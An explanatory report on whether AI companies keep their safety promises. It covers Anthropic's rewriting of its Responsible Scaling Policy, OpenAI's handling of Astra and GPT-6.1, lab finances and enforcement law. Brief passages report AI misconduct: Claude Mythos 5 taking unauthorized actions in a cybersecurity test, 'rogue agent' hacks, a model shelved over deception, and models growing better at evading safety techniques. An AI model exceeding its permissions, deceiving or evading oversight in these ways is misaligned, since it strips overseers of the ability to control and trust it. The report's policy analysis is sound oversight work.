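The original Astra came closer to that test. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on September 1, 2026, concluded that the model met the company's Critical threshold for hacking, the first model OpenAI had placed at that level. Besides its August pauses, OpenAI had responded to the Hugging Face incident by stopping research runs in which its most advanced models could execute code or reach the internet. It reviewed each run before letting it resume. It released Astra in September with stronger safeguards. OpenAI judged its own compliance, but this is the sequence an if-then commitment is supposed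 to produce.

It is less clear which promise, if any, required OpenAI to shelve GPT-6.1. The framework's 2025 thresholds cover biological and chemical weapons, hacking and AI self-improvement, but not deception as such. In August 2026 OpenAI had said it would require stronger evidence of good behavior throughout training, without publishing a pass mark. It seems to have held the model to an internal standard that outsiders could not have enforced.

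Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, credits OpenAI for the decision but argues that a private company should not be the one to make it. The episode supports both points. OpenAI gave up an imminent release when its own tests went badly, but no published rule would clearly have stopped it from launching.

### Do companies keep cheap promises more often?

If companies weigh the cost of keeping a promise against the value of being trusted, they should be more likely to keep cheap promises than expensive ones. Some of the scores on the White House commitments fit that prediction.

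| What the company promised | Companies that showed they had done it, out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Report what its models can do | 16 |
| Join a forum for sharing information | 16 |
| Report uses its models are unsuitable for | 15 |
| Share information with other companies | 9 |
| Share information with the government | 2 |
| Test for all the risks named in the promise | 2 |
| Run a program to detect insider threats | 1 |
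| Help citizens understand AI | 0 |

Describing what a model can do is also advertising, and joining a forum commits a company to little. Testing for every listed danger takes much more money and expertise. But the last row doesn't fit this explanation, because helping citizens understand AI would cost a large company almost nothing. That promise is also worded very broadly, and the researchers may have judged it by a stricter standard than the companies had in mind.

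Secrecy could produce the same pattern even if cost made no difference to whether companies keep their promises. Suppose companies keep 80 percent of their cheap promises and 80 percent of their expensive ones. If they publish proof for 90 percent of the cheap promises they keep but only 25 percent of the expensive ones, a study of public documents would find evidence that they kept 72 percent of their cheap promises and 20 percent of their expensive ones. Security measures are both expensive and secret, so the study can't show whether cost or secrecy explains the pattern.

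Individual cases don't show whether labs break promises more often when keeping them is expensive, either. Mistral and Z.ai failed to keep a promise that was easy to keep, while OpenAI accepted expensive delays over Astra and reportedly failed to deliver expensive computing power. There are too few such cases to calculate a rate, and companies have more reason to announce a sacrifice they made than one they avoided.

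Counting broken promises would also miss the pause pledges, because a company can rewrite such a pledge without breaking it, as General Motors did with its retirees' health plan. These pledges could be the most expensive to keep.

A fair test would need a dated list of promises, an estimate of what each would cost, and an outside check on what the company did when each came due. Wang and colleagues suggest a modest first step, in which companies would report what they did to keep a promise six months after making it. They want those reports to show whether the company changed anything, since a company can score well by promising what it already does.

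## Why did Anthropic withdraw its promise to pause?

Anthropic withdrew the promise in February 2026 because it thought it might soon build models that needed safeguards no company could provide alone. Keeping the promise could then have meant pausing for years while its rivals continued. This is the best-documented case of an AI company rewriting a major safety promise, because Anthropic published each version of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) and its employees argued about the change in public.

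### The promise and its exceptions

The 2023 policy set out AI Safety Levels (ASLs), with stricter safeguards for more capable models. Anthropic committed "to pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever it could build models that it could not yet safeguard (quoted in Mowshowitz, *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, 2026). For example, if a model could help an amateur make a biological weapon and Anthropic could not yet reliably block such requests, it would have to hold the model back until it could.

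The promise always had an exception for dangerous rivals. GovAI explains that the first version allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency," such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. Version 2.0 let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a rival was about to pass a danger threshold without equivalent protection. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act.

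| Version | Date | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | September 2023 | Promised to pause if safeguards fell behind |
| 2.0 | October 2024 | Made testing rules more flexible and widened the exception for rivals |
| 2.1 | March 2025 | Dropped a promise to define the next level's tests in advance |
| 2.2 | May 2025 | Excluded more kinds of insider from the protections against theft |
| 3.0 | February 2026 | Dropped the promise to pause, and added a safety roadmap and risk reports |
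| 3.1 | April 2026 | Stated that Anthropic could still choose to pause |
| 3.2 | April 2026 | Gave the company's oversight trust more say over outside reviews |
| 3.3 | May 2026 | Revised the threshold for new biological and chemical weapons |
| 3.4 | July 2026 | Revised the threshold for automated research and the rules for sharing risk reports |

### The safeguards of May 2025

Anthropic kept the promise the first time it required something substantial. By May 2025 the company could no longer make a good case that its models gave little help to people trying to make chemical or biological weapons, so it activated the ASL-3 safeguards. These included classifiers, which are separate AI systems that scan users' requests and the model's answers for dangerous content. Anthropic says it did this at a reasonable cost.

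The promise seems to have made a difference. Holden Karnofsky helped develop the idea of responsible scaling policies in 2023 and later led the work on version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy (the RSP). In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026), he writes that Anthropic would not have made its models so hard to misuse without something like the RSP. He says the classifiers that guard against misuse needed help from many teams with other priorities, and the policy gave those teams a shared goal. But he isn't sure the result justified the effort.

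ASL-3's security requirements were less clear. Some employees thought they included protection against theft by skilled colleagues with authorized access, while others thought they didn't. Version 2.2 settled the question that same month by excluding sophisticated insiders from the threats ASL-3 had to cover. Anthropic argued that someone seeking a weapon was more likely to trick a model into helping than to steal it. The argument is sensible, but Anthropic was also narrowing the standard just as it had to comply.

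### Anthropic's three reasons

The first reason was that tests gave ambiguous results. Anthropic's models passed most of the quick biology tests, so the company could not argue that the risk was low, but passing didn't prove the risk was high. A longer laboratory trial was also inconclusive, and such trials take so long that stronger models are available before they finish. In 2025 Anthropic had responded to this doubt by applying the safeguards anyway, but that is much harder to justify when the safeguard is a pause that could last for years.

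Ambiguity also lets a company decide that it hasn't crossed a threshold. On February 10, 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the threshold for automating AI research, but said that ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective judgment than it would like. The threshold was a model that could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company. Two weeks later, version 3.0 removed this threshold, which Anthropic was finding it difficult to stay below, and kept only a much higher one. Anthropic did publish a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, so it was not simply avoiding scrutiny.

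The second reason was political. Anthropic had hoped that its thresholds would help persuade governments to require similar safeguards from every developer, but US policy had shifted toward competitiveness and economic growth. GovAI replies that if only regulation can solve the problem, Anthropic should have pushed harder for it. Politics also doesn't explain the timing well, because Karnofsky says the poor prospects for regulation were not a recent discovery.

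The third and most persuasive reason was that some safeguards were beyond any single company. The research organization RAND found that stopping top-priority operations by the world's most capable hackers was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. The old policy gave few details about its higher levels, but Karnofsky says people generally understood them to require protection against state-backed attackers. Anthropic's leaders thought its models had a reasonable chance of reaching those levels within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to be ready by then without pausing, or restricting the models so severely that the effect would be much the same.

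However, Anthropic says it recognized from the start that it would probably find some of the later safeguards "difficult or impossible" to achieve alone, and that it had hoped governments would help. The hardest part of its promise therefore depended on others, and Anthropic did not make that dependence prominent.

All three reasons support Anthropic's broader argument that if a careful company pauses alone, the developers with the weakest protections will set the pace, and the careful company will lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen.

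### What replaced the promise

Version 3.0 separates what Anthropic plans to do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry. For a model that could automate AI research, it recommends that every developer make a strong argument that even a powerful state could not use or steal the model to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic itself promises to pursue ambitious security projects, keep and analyze records of its critical development work, and test its models for dangerous tendencies. It also kept its ASL-3 safeguards and weakened only its promises about future models.

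The policy added two kinds of public document. A Frontier Safety Roadmap sets goals for the company's safety work, and Anthropic reports on whether it meets them. By April 2026 it had launched its security research projects and finished an internal report on data retention, which met two of the goals. These were modest achievements, since launching a project is much easier than making it succeed, but Anthropic then set more detailed goals for the projects.

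Anthropic issues Risk Reports every three to six months. They also cover models that only its staff use, if those models pose significantly greater risks than the public ones. In each report, the company must explain why it thinks the benefits justify the risks. If its case for going ahead depends heavily on the danger that rivals' models already pose, the board and the oversight trust must both approve the report.

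An outside review is compulsory only if the report covers a "highly capable" model, meaning one that has crossed the threshold for automated research, and the public version leaves out so much that readers can't judge its conclusions. Anthropic was running trial reviews before any model met these conditions, and since April 2026 the trust has been able to request a review at any time. Even so, GovAI thinks the system still relies mostly on Anthropic "grading its own homework."

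An appendix on competitors contains what remains of the promise to delay:

- If Anthropic has a highly capable model, or is about to have one, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match it, it will delay as needed to show that it has contained the risk of catastrophe. This promise ends when it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can show the same, it will delay until its own protections are at least as good.
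- If one competitor adopts a better safeguard that Anthropic could match at a similar cost, it will make a significant effort to do so, but won't necessarily delay.

None of these promises requires Anthropic to delay in a close race with even one careless rival, which is the situation it says it fears. Anthropic also concedes in the appendix that it often won't know enough about its competitors to tell which case applies. The old policy required it to keep its safeguards unless it could point to a dangerous rival. Now it must delay only if it has good evidence about its rivals, so uncertainty that once favored caution favors going ahead.

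### Changes since February

The threshold for automated research determines when outside review and most of these promises apply, and Anthropic has revised it twice since version 3.0. Under version 3.4, the threshold is met if a model could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI doubles the overall rate of progress.

Anthropic gives an example of the second route. If computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each improve threefold in a normal year, the combined improvement is 3 × 3 = 9 times. Doubling the rate means making two years' progress in one, or 9 × 9 = 81 times. Under version 3.4, overall progress must actually accelerate. Suppose progress would have slowed to 3 times a year without AI tools, and the tools keep it at 9. The tools have doubled the rate, since a 9-times improvement would otherwise have taken two years,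 but they have not met this test because progress is no faster than before.

Anthropic's reason is that it wants to detect runaway self-improvement, and steady progress isn't a sign of that. This is reasonable, but it means AI could be doing much of the company's research before the strictest rules apply.

Other revisions loosened some commitments and tightened others. Version 3.3 raised the capability needed to cross the threshold for new weapons, from giving significant help to replacing scarce expert knowledge. It also lowered the scale of harm required, from far worse than COVID-19 to comparable or worse. Version 3.4 requires Anthropic to disclose when it removes material from a public Risk Report. But it guarantees the full report to only 200 employees. Employees with ordinary clearance, who were previously guaranteed the full report, now receive a lightly edited version.

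### A breach or a permitted change?

Karnofsky argues that people should judge a revision on its merits, without treating change itself as dishonorable. He says rigid promises can direct effort to the wrong work and encourage people to meet the letter of a rule while ignoring its purpose. He hoped such policies would encourage companies to improve their safeguards and give regulators something to build on, and a voluntary pause was never one of his main goals. But he accepts that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself to pause.

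Critics replied that employees had encouraged that impression. Mowshowitz quotes Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, as saying Anthropic staff told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. When another critic complained that the policy didn't make clear when Anthropic would pause, the Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger answered that the conditions were "very clear." One of his examples was a commitment to set the conditions for halting beyond ASL-3 by the time the company reached ASL-3. Two months before Anthropic activated ASL-3, version 2.1 of the policy dropped the closely related promise to define the next level's tests in advance. Hubinger later said he had meant only that the policy specified where the lines were, not that they would never move.

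Another employee, Drake Thomas, supported version 3.0 but conceded that the original text and many employees' statements deserved criticism for making the commitments sound much firmer than they proved to be. He agreed that the policy had played some role in recruiting people who cared about safety. He doubted that the policy had weakened the case for regulation, because it was meant to show that such rules could work. California and New York have since passed laws requiring safety frameworks, which supports his view.

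Even Habryka thought Anthropic was right to drop the policy, which he called unworkable. He objected that the company should never have published it and should face the consequences of breaking it. GovAI reacted negatively at first but came to a more favorable view. It compared three choices: keeping the promise and falling behind, keeping it and relying on the exception for rivals, or dropping it openly. It preferred the last because the exception would have tempted the company to understate how much risk its own models added. But it warned that other companies might use the change as an excuse to weaken their own promises without becoming more transparent.

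Anthropic broke a promise in the ordinary sense of the word, although it had always reserved the right to revise the policy. It gave notice before the hardest requirements applied, which is more honest than abandoning them on the day they came due. But it had used the word "commit," its employees had defended the policy as a real constraint, and some people had joined the company partly because of it. They had good reason to expect Anthropic to keep the promise.

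### The delays of 2026

Anthropic dropped its promise to pause but later stopped training unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents, according to *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026). In one, Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions during a cybersecurity test by the UK's AI Security Institute. In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower progress across the industry in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026).

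On November 30, Amodei announced that Anthropic had also delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company wanted time to improve its alignment work and the security of its model weights. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that no incident prompted the delay and that Anthropic moved more than 100 technical employees from developing more capable models to work such as alignment.

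In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei presents Anthropic's voluntary measures as first steps toward the legislation he proposes for the industry. The company has also begun working with independent evaluators who have access similar to an employee's. He still considers a general pause neither feasible nor desirable, but says Anthropic would stop if it believed that AI could not be built safely.

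*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling the delay "very substantial" because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks could therefore erase a large part of Anthropic's lead, but the delay may do much less to slow the field as a whole, because rivals can keep working.

But Anthropic was mainly seeking better protection for one particular model. The extra six weeks will have been worthwhile if they prevent a theft or reveal a dangerous flaw, even if other companies reach the same capabilities on schedule.

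The delay is some evidence against the most cynical reading of version 3.0. In April Mowshowitz had promised to admit publicly that he was wrong if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period at significant cost. A six-week delay is a real sacrifice, but it is far shorter than the years that Karnofsky thought the old policy might require.

### Promises made by a growing company

Anthropic was growing fast, not in financial distress, when it dropped the promise. By September it was reportedly preparing to go public at a valuation of around a trillion dollars. Studebaker likewise weakened its pension funding in a good year.

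Growth can make a promise to pause more expensive. If a pause costs a company a tenth of its sales, it costs $10 million a month when monthly sales are $100 million and $100 million a month when they reach $1 billion. Trust may also become more valuable, since a larger company has more customers and regulators to reassure, but its value would have to grow tenfold to keep the promise equally attractive.

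Anthropic's conduct fits this account. It applied the ASL-3 safeguards when it could afford them, withdrew the promise that might have required it to stop for years, and later accepted a delay of weeks. The same events also fit Karnofsky's explanation that the company learned from a badly designed policy. He had been pushing for the change for about a year, and employees were discussing something similar as early as January 2025, so the change was not a sudden reaction to a rival.

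The replacement policy partly helps to distinguish the two explanations. If bad design had been the only problem, Anthropic could have replaced the old promise with better-designed ones that still limited its freedom. GovAI suggested guaranteeing a minimum level of staff or investment for safety goals, or requiring the board to approve the release of Anthropic's most capable models. Version 3.0 included neither and instead required more disclosure, which suggests that both the old policy's flaws and the disadvantages of being bound influenced Anthropic's decision.

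The November delay also had no condition stated in advance, which is what made the original promise valuable to outsiders. Anthropic chose the new standard, the length of the delay and when to announce it. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee quoted by Nolan, had responded to the summer's pauses by calling for "predictable, verifiable pacing" in place of ad hoc decisions. Amodei hopes to formalize Anthropic's new measures over time. Unless that happens, outsiders can't know when the company would be obliged to delay again.

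## How much pressure are AI labs under, and does such pressure weaken safety?

In late 2026 Anthropic had plenty of cash, but it had agreed to spend far more than it was earning and had rivals only a few months behind it. OpenAI and xAI publish less about their finances, and their last known figures look weaker. Research on airlines, workplaces and coal mines suggests that financial pressure can make firms less safe, although the effects vary and some studies find none.

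### Anthropic's profits and losses

The fullest public account of an AI lab's finances is Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company must file before it sells shares to the public. Anthropic filed it on October 26 and added third-quarter results a week later. Revenue that quarter was $17.0 billion, up from $11.6 billion the quarter before and $1.4 billion a year earlier, but the company went from an operating profit of $974 million to an operating loss of $567 million.

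In an amended filing, Anthropic gave two main reasons for its $567 million third-quarter operating loss (quoted in Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). It had spent $5.0 billion on computing power under short-term deals, which cost much more than long-term ones. It had also recorded a $2.0 billion non-cash charge for matching employees' charitable donations. Without that charge, it would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion.

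The net loss was much larger, at $23.3 billion, but $21.9 billion of it came from revaluing convertible notes and similar instruments. A convertible note is a loan that the lender can exchange for shares. Suppose a company borrows $100 and the lender may take ten shares instead of repayment. If the share price rises from $10 to $30, those shares are worth $300, and the company records a $200 loss even though it has paid no cash. The loss matters to existing shareholders, who give up $300 of shares for a $100 loan. But it can't leave the company short of cash, and it grows as investors value the company more highly.

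Anthropic's finances do not suggest distress. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) estimates that it had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion of it. Computing and infrastructure costs fell from 160 percent of revenue in 2025 to 48 percent in the first half of 2026, according to *Anthropic 首次公开招股书* (Huxiu, 2026).

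### Bills that depend on growth

The spending commitments are more worrying than the losses. Anthropic has agreed to purchases and leases worth $895.4 billion, nearly all for computing. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) reports that $69.8 billion is due within 12 months and about $447.5 billion by the end of 2030. The amount due by 2030 averages roughly $105 billion a year, while revenue at the third-quarter rate is $68 billion a year. If revenue stopped growing now, it would not cover the computing costs, let alone salaries.

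Anthropic's revenue is still growing. It rose 47 percent in the third quarter, and two more quarters of growth at that rate would bring it to about $147 billion a year. The company could also get out of some of its commitments, since about $213.8 billion of them can be terminated or depend on conditions that must first be met. But the total excludes another $150 billion to $175 billion that Anthropic expects to pay under deals with no fixed dollar amount.

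Anthropic's customers have made no such long commitments. About 79 percent of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came from services that customers pay for as they use them. Much of its revenue comes from a few large customers, including Microsoft and SpaceX, which owns a rival lab. In a survey of nearly 1,000 companies by the consultancy Bain, 40 percent reported that AI had cut their costs by less than 10 percent, according to Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (June 2026). Customers like these could cut back within months, while some of Anthropic's computing contracts require it to pay even for capacity it doesn't use.

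This mismatch could put pressure on safety spending even at a solvent company. Suppose a lab has revenue of 100 and owes 60 for computing under fixed contracts. It spends 10 on safety and 25 on everything else, leaving a profit of 5. If revenue falls to 80, the lab still owes the 60, so it has only 20 for safety and other work that used to cost 35. It must borrow, use its savings or cut that work by more than 40 percent.

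In such a squeeze, suppliers would have a stronger claim under their contracts than the public has under a policy the lab can revise. *Anthropic's IPO filing outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) reports Anthropic's warning that failing to meet some obligations could also put it in default on others, force it to repay debt sooner and endanger its access to computing power. A manager choosing between paying a supplier and funding a safety team would therefore have good reason to pay the supplier.

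Studebaker also relied on years of future sales to fund its pension plan, but its promise to workers was itself the debt that growth had to cover. An AI lab's debts are to computing suppliers, and its safety promise has to compete with those debts.

### OpenAI, xAI and labs with rich owners

OpenAI has not yet had to disclose its accounts in the same way. It has put off going public, probably until 2027, according to Barmann (2026), in *Anthropic Is Pressing on With Thursday IPO, Despite a Spooked Market*. CNBC reported in February 2026 that OpenAI had revenue of about $13 billion in 2025 and used about $8 billion in cash. OpenAI had told investors to expect around $600 billion in computing spending by 2030. Three months earlier, its chief executive, Sam Altman, had cited commitments of about $1.4 trillion over eight years. The two figures cover different periods, but the gap suggests that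 some of the larger sum was never firmly committed.

xAI was in a weaker position before it became part of SpaceX. Bloomberg reported in January 2026 that it had lost $1.46 billion in the third quarter of 2025 on revenue of only $107 million. It could not have supported itself on those sales, so it depended on investors and now depends on its owner. SpaceX sold shares to the public in June 2026, as Parekh (2026), in *AI*, notes, which gives it another way to raise money but also more shareholders to satisfy.

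These figures for OpenAI and xAI are about a year old, and Anthropic's quarterly revenue grew twelvefold in a year, so the comparison is rough. The contrast with Google DeepMind and Meta is clearer. Google's parent company, Alphabet, made a net profit of about $100 billion in 2024, and Meta made about $62 billion, mostly from advertising. Both companies can lose money on AI for years without putting themselves at risk.

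Google DeepMind and Meta have more money behind them than Anthropic and OpenAI, but all four weakened or dropped their pledges to pause. This suggests that a shortage of money is not the main reason labs weaken their safety promises. A rich owner protects a lab from bankruptcy but not from competition, and it may still expect the lab to help defend its main business.

### Which pressures are present now

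Four pressures on AI labs are easy to confuse because all of them involve money.

| Pressure | Late 2026 | If funding tightened |
|---|---|---|
| Running out of cash | Remote at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, and harder to judge at OpenAI | Would appear first at labs that spend more than they earn |
| Fixed commitments | Present, though growth has so far kept pace at Anthropic | Would become severe, because the bills would stay the same |
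| Rivals' releases | Present at every lab | Could ease if rivals slowed too, or worsen as labs fought over fewer customers |
| Public shareholders | Present at Alphabet, Meta and SpaceX, and beginning at Anthropic | A falling share price would make it costlier to raise money and keep staff |

A cash shortage weakens a firm's reason to keep a promise by lowering its chance of surviving to benefit from trust, while competition does so by increasing what the firm gives up to keep it. For now, competition matters more. Tech Trenches' blog post *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* points out that Anthropic's promise to pause was in place when the company was worth $4 billion and gone when it was worth $380 billion. The post rightly doesn't claim that the higher valuation caused the change, but the timing rules out financial distress as an explanation.

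Public shareholders are the newest source of pressure on Anthropic, which scheduled its listing for November 19. Its founders keep 50.1 percent of the votes on most matters, so investors can't easily replace them. Its legal form also lets directors weigh the public's interest against profit. But investors can sell their shares, and a company with bills this large may need to raise money again. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University, interviewed in *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (Ortutay, 2026), expects the real test to come when the public benefit becomes costly.

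### What Anthropic tells investors about safety

Anthropic warns investors that competition could work against safety. Its success depends on having some of the most capable models, and it says their abilities may "advance more rapidly than our ability to develop, validate, and implement" safety measures. It also says its models increasingly do its research, including safety research, and that a misaligned model could undermine that work. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, adds that some models have become better at evading safety techniques, so the company may become less able to measure their alignment.

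A prospectus is imperfect evidence of what a company intends. Lawyers list every risk they can think of, because shareholders may sue over one the company left out. The company also wants to sell shares, so it has a reason to play down anything that might reduce profits. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic understated both the danger and its willingness to pay for safety.

He also concludes from the filing that Anthropic will bring in outside evaluators on its own but will slow development only if the whole industry does. A month later, Anthropic did somewhat better than that by delaying its next model's pretraining without waiting for its rivals.

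In the November amendment, Anthropic warns more specifically that it "may imminently meet" its Responsible Scaling Policy's definition of dramatically faster progress due to AI. Meeting that definition triggers the policy's strictest rules, so the company could face them in its first months with public shareholders.

The filing also shows how much of the possible harm would fall on people other than shareholders. Anthropic says that no single insurer, and perhaps not even the whole insurance industry, could cover a catastrophic AI incident. Victims or the government would bear any losses beyond what shareholders have invested. Chakravorti (2026) objects in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors* that the company counts what AI could cost its shareholders but not what its products could cost everyone else. A prospectus is meant to describe risks to investors,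 so even investors who read it carefully will underprice the danger to the public.

### Does money trouble make firms less safe?

Airlines are the natural place to test whether financial pressure weakens safety, because their accidents and finances are both on public record. An early study, *Safety and Profits in the Airline Industry* (Golbe, 1986), found no statistically significant link between large US airlines' profits and their accidents. But serious accidents are so rare that a study of a few airlines could easily miss a real effect.

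*Profitability and Product Quality* (Rose, 1990) used more data, covering 35 large US airlines from 1957 to 1986. Rose compared each airline's accident rate with its operating margin the year before, so the cost of those accidents could not have caused the lower profits. A margin five percentage points higher was associated with about 5 percent fewer accidents the next year. The link was strongest among the smaller airlines. Profits did not vary at random, so other differences between good and bad years could explain part of the link.

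Debt could make an airline less safe or safer. Owners with little left to lose have less reason to pay for maintenance, but they also have a reason to prevent crashes, since one could put an airline out of business when it might have recovered. *Debt, Moral Hazard and Airline Safety* (Dionne and colleagues, 1997) examined the question among Canadian carriers. The results were mixed, and the role of finances depended on how weak the airline already was, so the study gives no simple figure for how many accidents a given amount of debt causes.

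The best evidence that a shortage of money itself weakens safety comes from ordinary workplaces, where injuries are common enough to count. *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety* (Cohn and Wardlaw, 2016) matched US government injury records to companies' accounts. Injury rates rose with debt and after a loss of cash, and fell after a gain. To test whether access to cash caused these changes, the study used events that affected it without making a firm's work more dangerous, such as a 2004 tax break that let companies bring foreign profits home cheaply. The study also found that a firm's value fell substantially as injuries rose, which suggests that firms short of cash were cutting safety spending that would have paid off later.

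### Pressure from investors

Safety can suffer even when a firm isn't short of cash. *Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety* (Caskey and Ozel, 2017) compared companies that just met or narrowly beat stock analysts' profit forecasts with companies that missed them or beat them comfortably. Injury rates were about 12 percent higher in the first group. Those companies seem to have increased workloads and cut spending to reach the target. The study can't show what any particular manager intended, but the higher injury rates are hard to explain otherwise.

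The link was weaker where workers had unions and where a company's insurance premiums responded more to injury claims. This fits the pension record, in which workers did better when someone could penalize an employer for failing them. The public that AI safety promises are meant to protect has no close equivalent to either protection.

Studies of how going public affects workplace safety have produced conflicting results. Gilje and Wittry (2021), in *Is Public Equity Deadly?*, found that coal mines became more productive but much less safe under the ownership of listed companies. Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Does Sunlight Kill Germs?*, found that injury rates fell after companies listed, and linked this to greater public scrutiny. Both findings could be right, since a listing brings demands for profit as well as attention from journalists and investors. The effect on an AI lab may depend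 on whether outsiders can see its safety work as easily as its quarterly results.

Quality can also recover while a firm is still in financial trouble. *How Do Firm Financial Conditions Affect Product Quality and Pricing?* (Phillips and Sertsios, 2013) tracked lost bags and late flights at US airlines. Service got worse when airlines were in distress but improved once they were in bankruptcy. A bankrupt company gets a break from its creditors and needs to win customers back. The finding may not apply to safety, though, because passengers notice lost bags at once.

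### How exposed an AI lab would be

Financial pressure can weaken safety more easily at an AI lab than at an airline. Airlines must meet maintenance rules however little money they have, and an inspector can ground an unsafe plane. AI labs face few comparable minimum standards, so they have more freedom to cut safety work. Airlines also learn from frequent minor incidents, while a lab that cuts its testing may see no change for years, until a rare and very serious failure. Nobody can calculate an accident rate for catastrophic AI risks, so managers and investors would get no early warning.

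Safety work such as OpenAI's new monitoring also uses computing power, the resource that labs are most short of. A lab could instead sell that capacity to customers or use it to train its next model. Even a lab with billions in the bank may be tempted to cut monitoring if it can't get enough chips. The studies of profits and debt don't measure this kind of scarcity.

Other differences favor the labs. Anthropic has far more cash relative to its current losses than a struggling airline does. Some safety work pays for itself because business customers want it, though those customers have less reason to care about dangers to other people. Many researchers joined these companies because they care about safety. They could easily find other jobs, which gives them bargaining power that Packard's retirees lacked.

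Financial trouble might also reduce the danger, since a lab that can't pay for computing power can't train a more capable model. But unlike a failed airline, which stops flying, a failed lab would leave its existing models behind. Its creditors would want the best price for them, and the highest bidder might not have a safety framework.

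## What can force an AI lab to keep its word today?

State attorneys general and the European Commission have the most power to hold AI labs to their safety promises. California requires large developers to follow their own safety frameworks, but developers can rewrite those frameworks, and the maximum fine is $1 million per violation. The European Union's AI Act imposes duties that companies can't rewrite and carries much larger fines. Laws against deception work better against false claims about a lab's current practices than against broken promises.

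| Constraint | Who can enforce it | What counts as a breach | Largest penalty | Can the company rewrite the promise first? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | State attorney general | Not following its own framework, missing reports, misleading statements | $1 million per violation | Yes, if it publishes a reason |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | State attorney general and financial regulator | Much the same | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Yes, if it publishes a reason |
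| EU AI Act | European Commission | Not assessing and reducing serious risks | 3% of yearly worldwide revenue, or €15 million if that is more | No |
| Consumer protection law | Attorneys general, the Federal Trade Commission and some private groups | Misleading or unfair conduct | Varies, and includes court orders | Usually, for future conduct |
| Securities law | Investors and the Securities and Exchange Commission | Misleading investors about something important | Investors' losses, plus fines | Yes, if it tells investors |
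| Public benefit duty | Shareholders with a large enough stake | Directors ignoring the public benefit | Usually a court order | The directors strike the balance themselves |

### California's duty to follow your own rules

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, places its main duties on companies that develop very large models and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish and follow a framework that covers the ten subjects listed in *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, including danger thresholds, safeguards, outside testing and the risks of using a model inside the company. They must also publish summaries of their risk assessments when they release a model, and regularly send the state a summary of the risks from internal use.

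The law leaves the content of the framework to the company. According to an analysis for the California Legislature, the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards" for what developers disclose. Suppose one lab promises not to release any model that could help an amateur make a biological weapon until outside experts have tried and failed to defeat the model's safeguards. A second lab promises only to review its test results and apply whatever safeguards it considers appropriate. If both release similar models after the same brief internal tests, the first has broken the law, but the second probably hasn't.

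A lab takes on more legal risk by promising more, just as an employer that put extra money into its pension plan risked a tax on taking it back. Publishing frameworks encourages labs to promise more, since customers and journalists can compare them and embarrass a company with a weak one. But the risk of embarrassment did not stop xAI from publishing a framework that reviewers graded F.

SB 53 requires Anthropic to follow its legal framework, which the company keeps separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic could therefore break a promise that appears only in the policy without necessarily violating that requirement. But SB 53 also bans materially misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, wherever the developer makes them, so the law could still apply to the policy. The ban exempts statements made reasonably and in good faith.

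Under SB 53, a company may rewrite its framework whenever it likes, without anyone's approval, even if the new version is weaker. It has 30 days after a material change to publish the new version and a justification. A lab could arguably loosen a rule on June 1, release a model on June 2 and publish the new version and its justification on July 1, though a court might hold the lab to the version on its website on the day of the release. Either way, SB 53 has no equivalent of the pension rule that stops an employer from cutting benefits workers have already earned.

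### The first alleged breach

In February 2026 a watchdog group, the Midas Project, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 when it released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI's framework called for special safeguards against deception and sabotage by models with high hacking ability. According to Fortune (2026), the Midas Project said the model had reached that level but OpenAI didn't seem to have put the safeguards in place. OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework, but conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous." OpenAI had tried to clarify the wording in the safety report it published with the model.

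OpenAI may have been right about what it originally meant, but it wrote the rule, found it unclear, and interpreted it itself as it released the model. Courts often read an ambiguous contract against whoever drafted it, but they may be less willing to do that when the result is a penalty. A vague framework could therefore protect a company in court as well as in public debate.

The Midas Project could not sue under SB 53, because only California's attorney general can sue for the law's penalty (*Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*). Members of a pension plan, by contrast, can sue their employer for benefits it owes them.

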